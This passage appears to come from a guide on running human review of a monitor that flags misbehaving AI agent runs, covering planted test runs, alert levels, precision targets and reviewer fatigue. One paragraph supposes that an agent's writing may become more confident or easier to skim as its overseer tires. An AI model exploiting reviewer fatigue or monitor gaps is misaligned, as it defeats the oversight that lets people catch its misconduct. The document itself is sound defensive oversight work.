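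Planting known bad runs gives a faster estimate of how many the software misses. If the company fed five a day to the monitor, it would have 300 results after two months. The monitor and filter together are expected to catch 86% of bad runs, and 300 results would be enough to measure that rate to within about four percentage points. Two of the five could go to the reviewers as test cases, while the software removed the other three from the queue. The two extra cases would raise the average load to just over 60 a day, so the lowest-scoring level 3 cases would sometimes have to go to the auditors. Planted runs can only test for misconduct that somebody has thought of, which is another reason to keep some random checks.

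### What to measure and what to change

Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be overwhelmed long before they miss a specific failure. A company that waits for an incident may therefore learn too late that its reviewers have stopped reading the alerts. The targets below are starting points to adjust with experience, since no study has established the right ones.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | What to change if the team misses the target |
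|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate (opened by the deadline) | 100% | 95% | 90% | Add reviewers, or send fewer alerts to that level |
| Median time from alert to first action | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 working day | Fix the paging, or rewrite alerts that take long to understand |
| Precision | At least 50% | 10–30% | 2–10% | Move kinds of alert between levels, or adjust the filter |
| Test cases caught | 95% | 90% | 80% | Shorten review blocks, and vary the test cases |

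Any single measure can mislead. If reviewers open every alert on time but catch fewer test cases, they are probably clicking through the queue, and praising them for speed would make that worse. If they catch the test cases but take longer each week, the alerts may have become harder to understand. If precision at level 3 rises above its range, the level may contain a kind of case that belongs higher up, or the filter may have become so strict that it discards true alerts. Auditors can find out which explanation is right by reading more of the discarded alerts for a few weeks.

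The software should record when it raised an alert, when somebody opened it, what they did first and when they decided. Allendoerfer and colleagues combined alert records with voice recordings to time the gap between an alert and the controller's response, but they could not tell how much of that time the controller spent noticing the alert and how much deciding what to do. Reviewers' software can easily separate the time before somebody opens an alert from the time after. A long wait before anyone opens an alert is usually a staffing or paging problem, while a long wait afterward suggests that the alert lacked information the reviewer needed to decide.

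Managers should also compare the share of agents that reviewers release early in a block with the share they release near the end. Mitchell and colleagues describe tracking how people's acceptance rates change as they tire, and suggest checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. If the share released rises during each block while the mix of cases stays the same, the blocks are too long.

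Level 1 produces about 180 alerts a month, enough to notice if its precision falls from 67% to 50%. Two test cases a day spread over three levels give only about 20 per level each month, so reviewers who normally catch 90% of them could easily catch 80% one month by chance. The company should therefore judge the catch rate every quarter. It should also have a second reviewer label a sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision, because precision depends on who decides what counts as a true alert.
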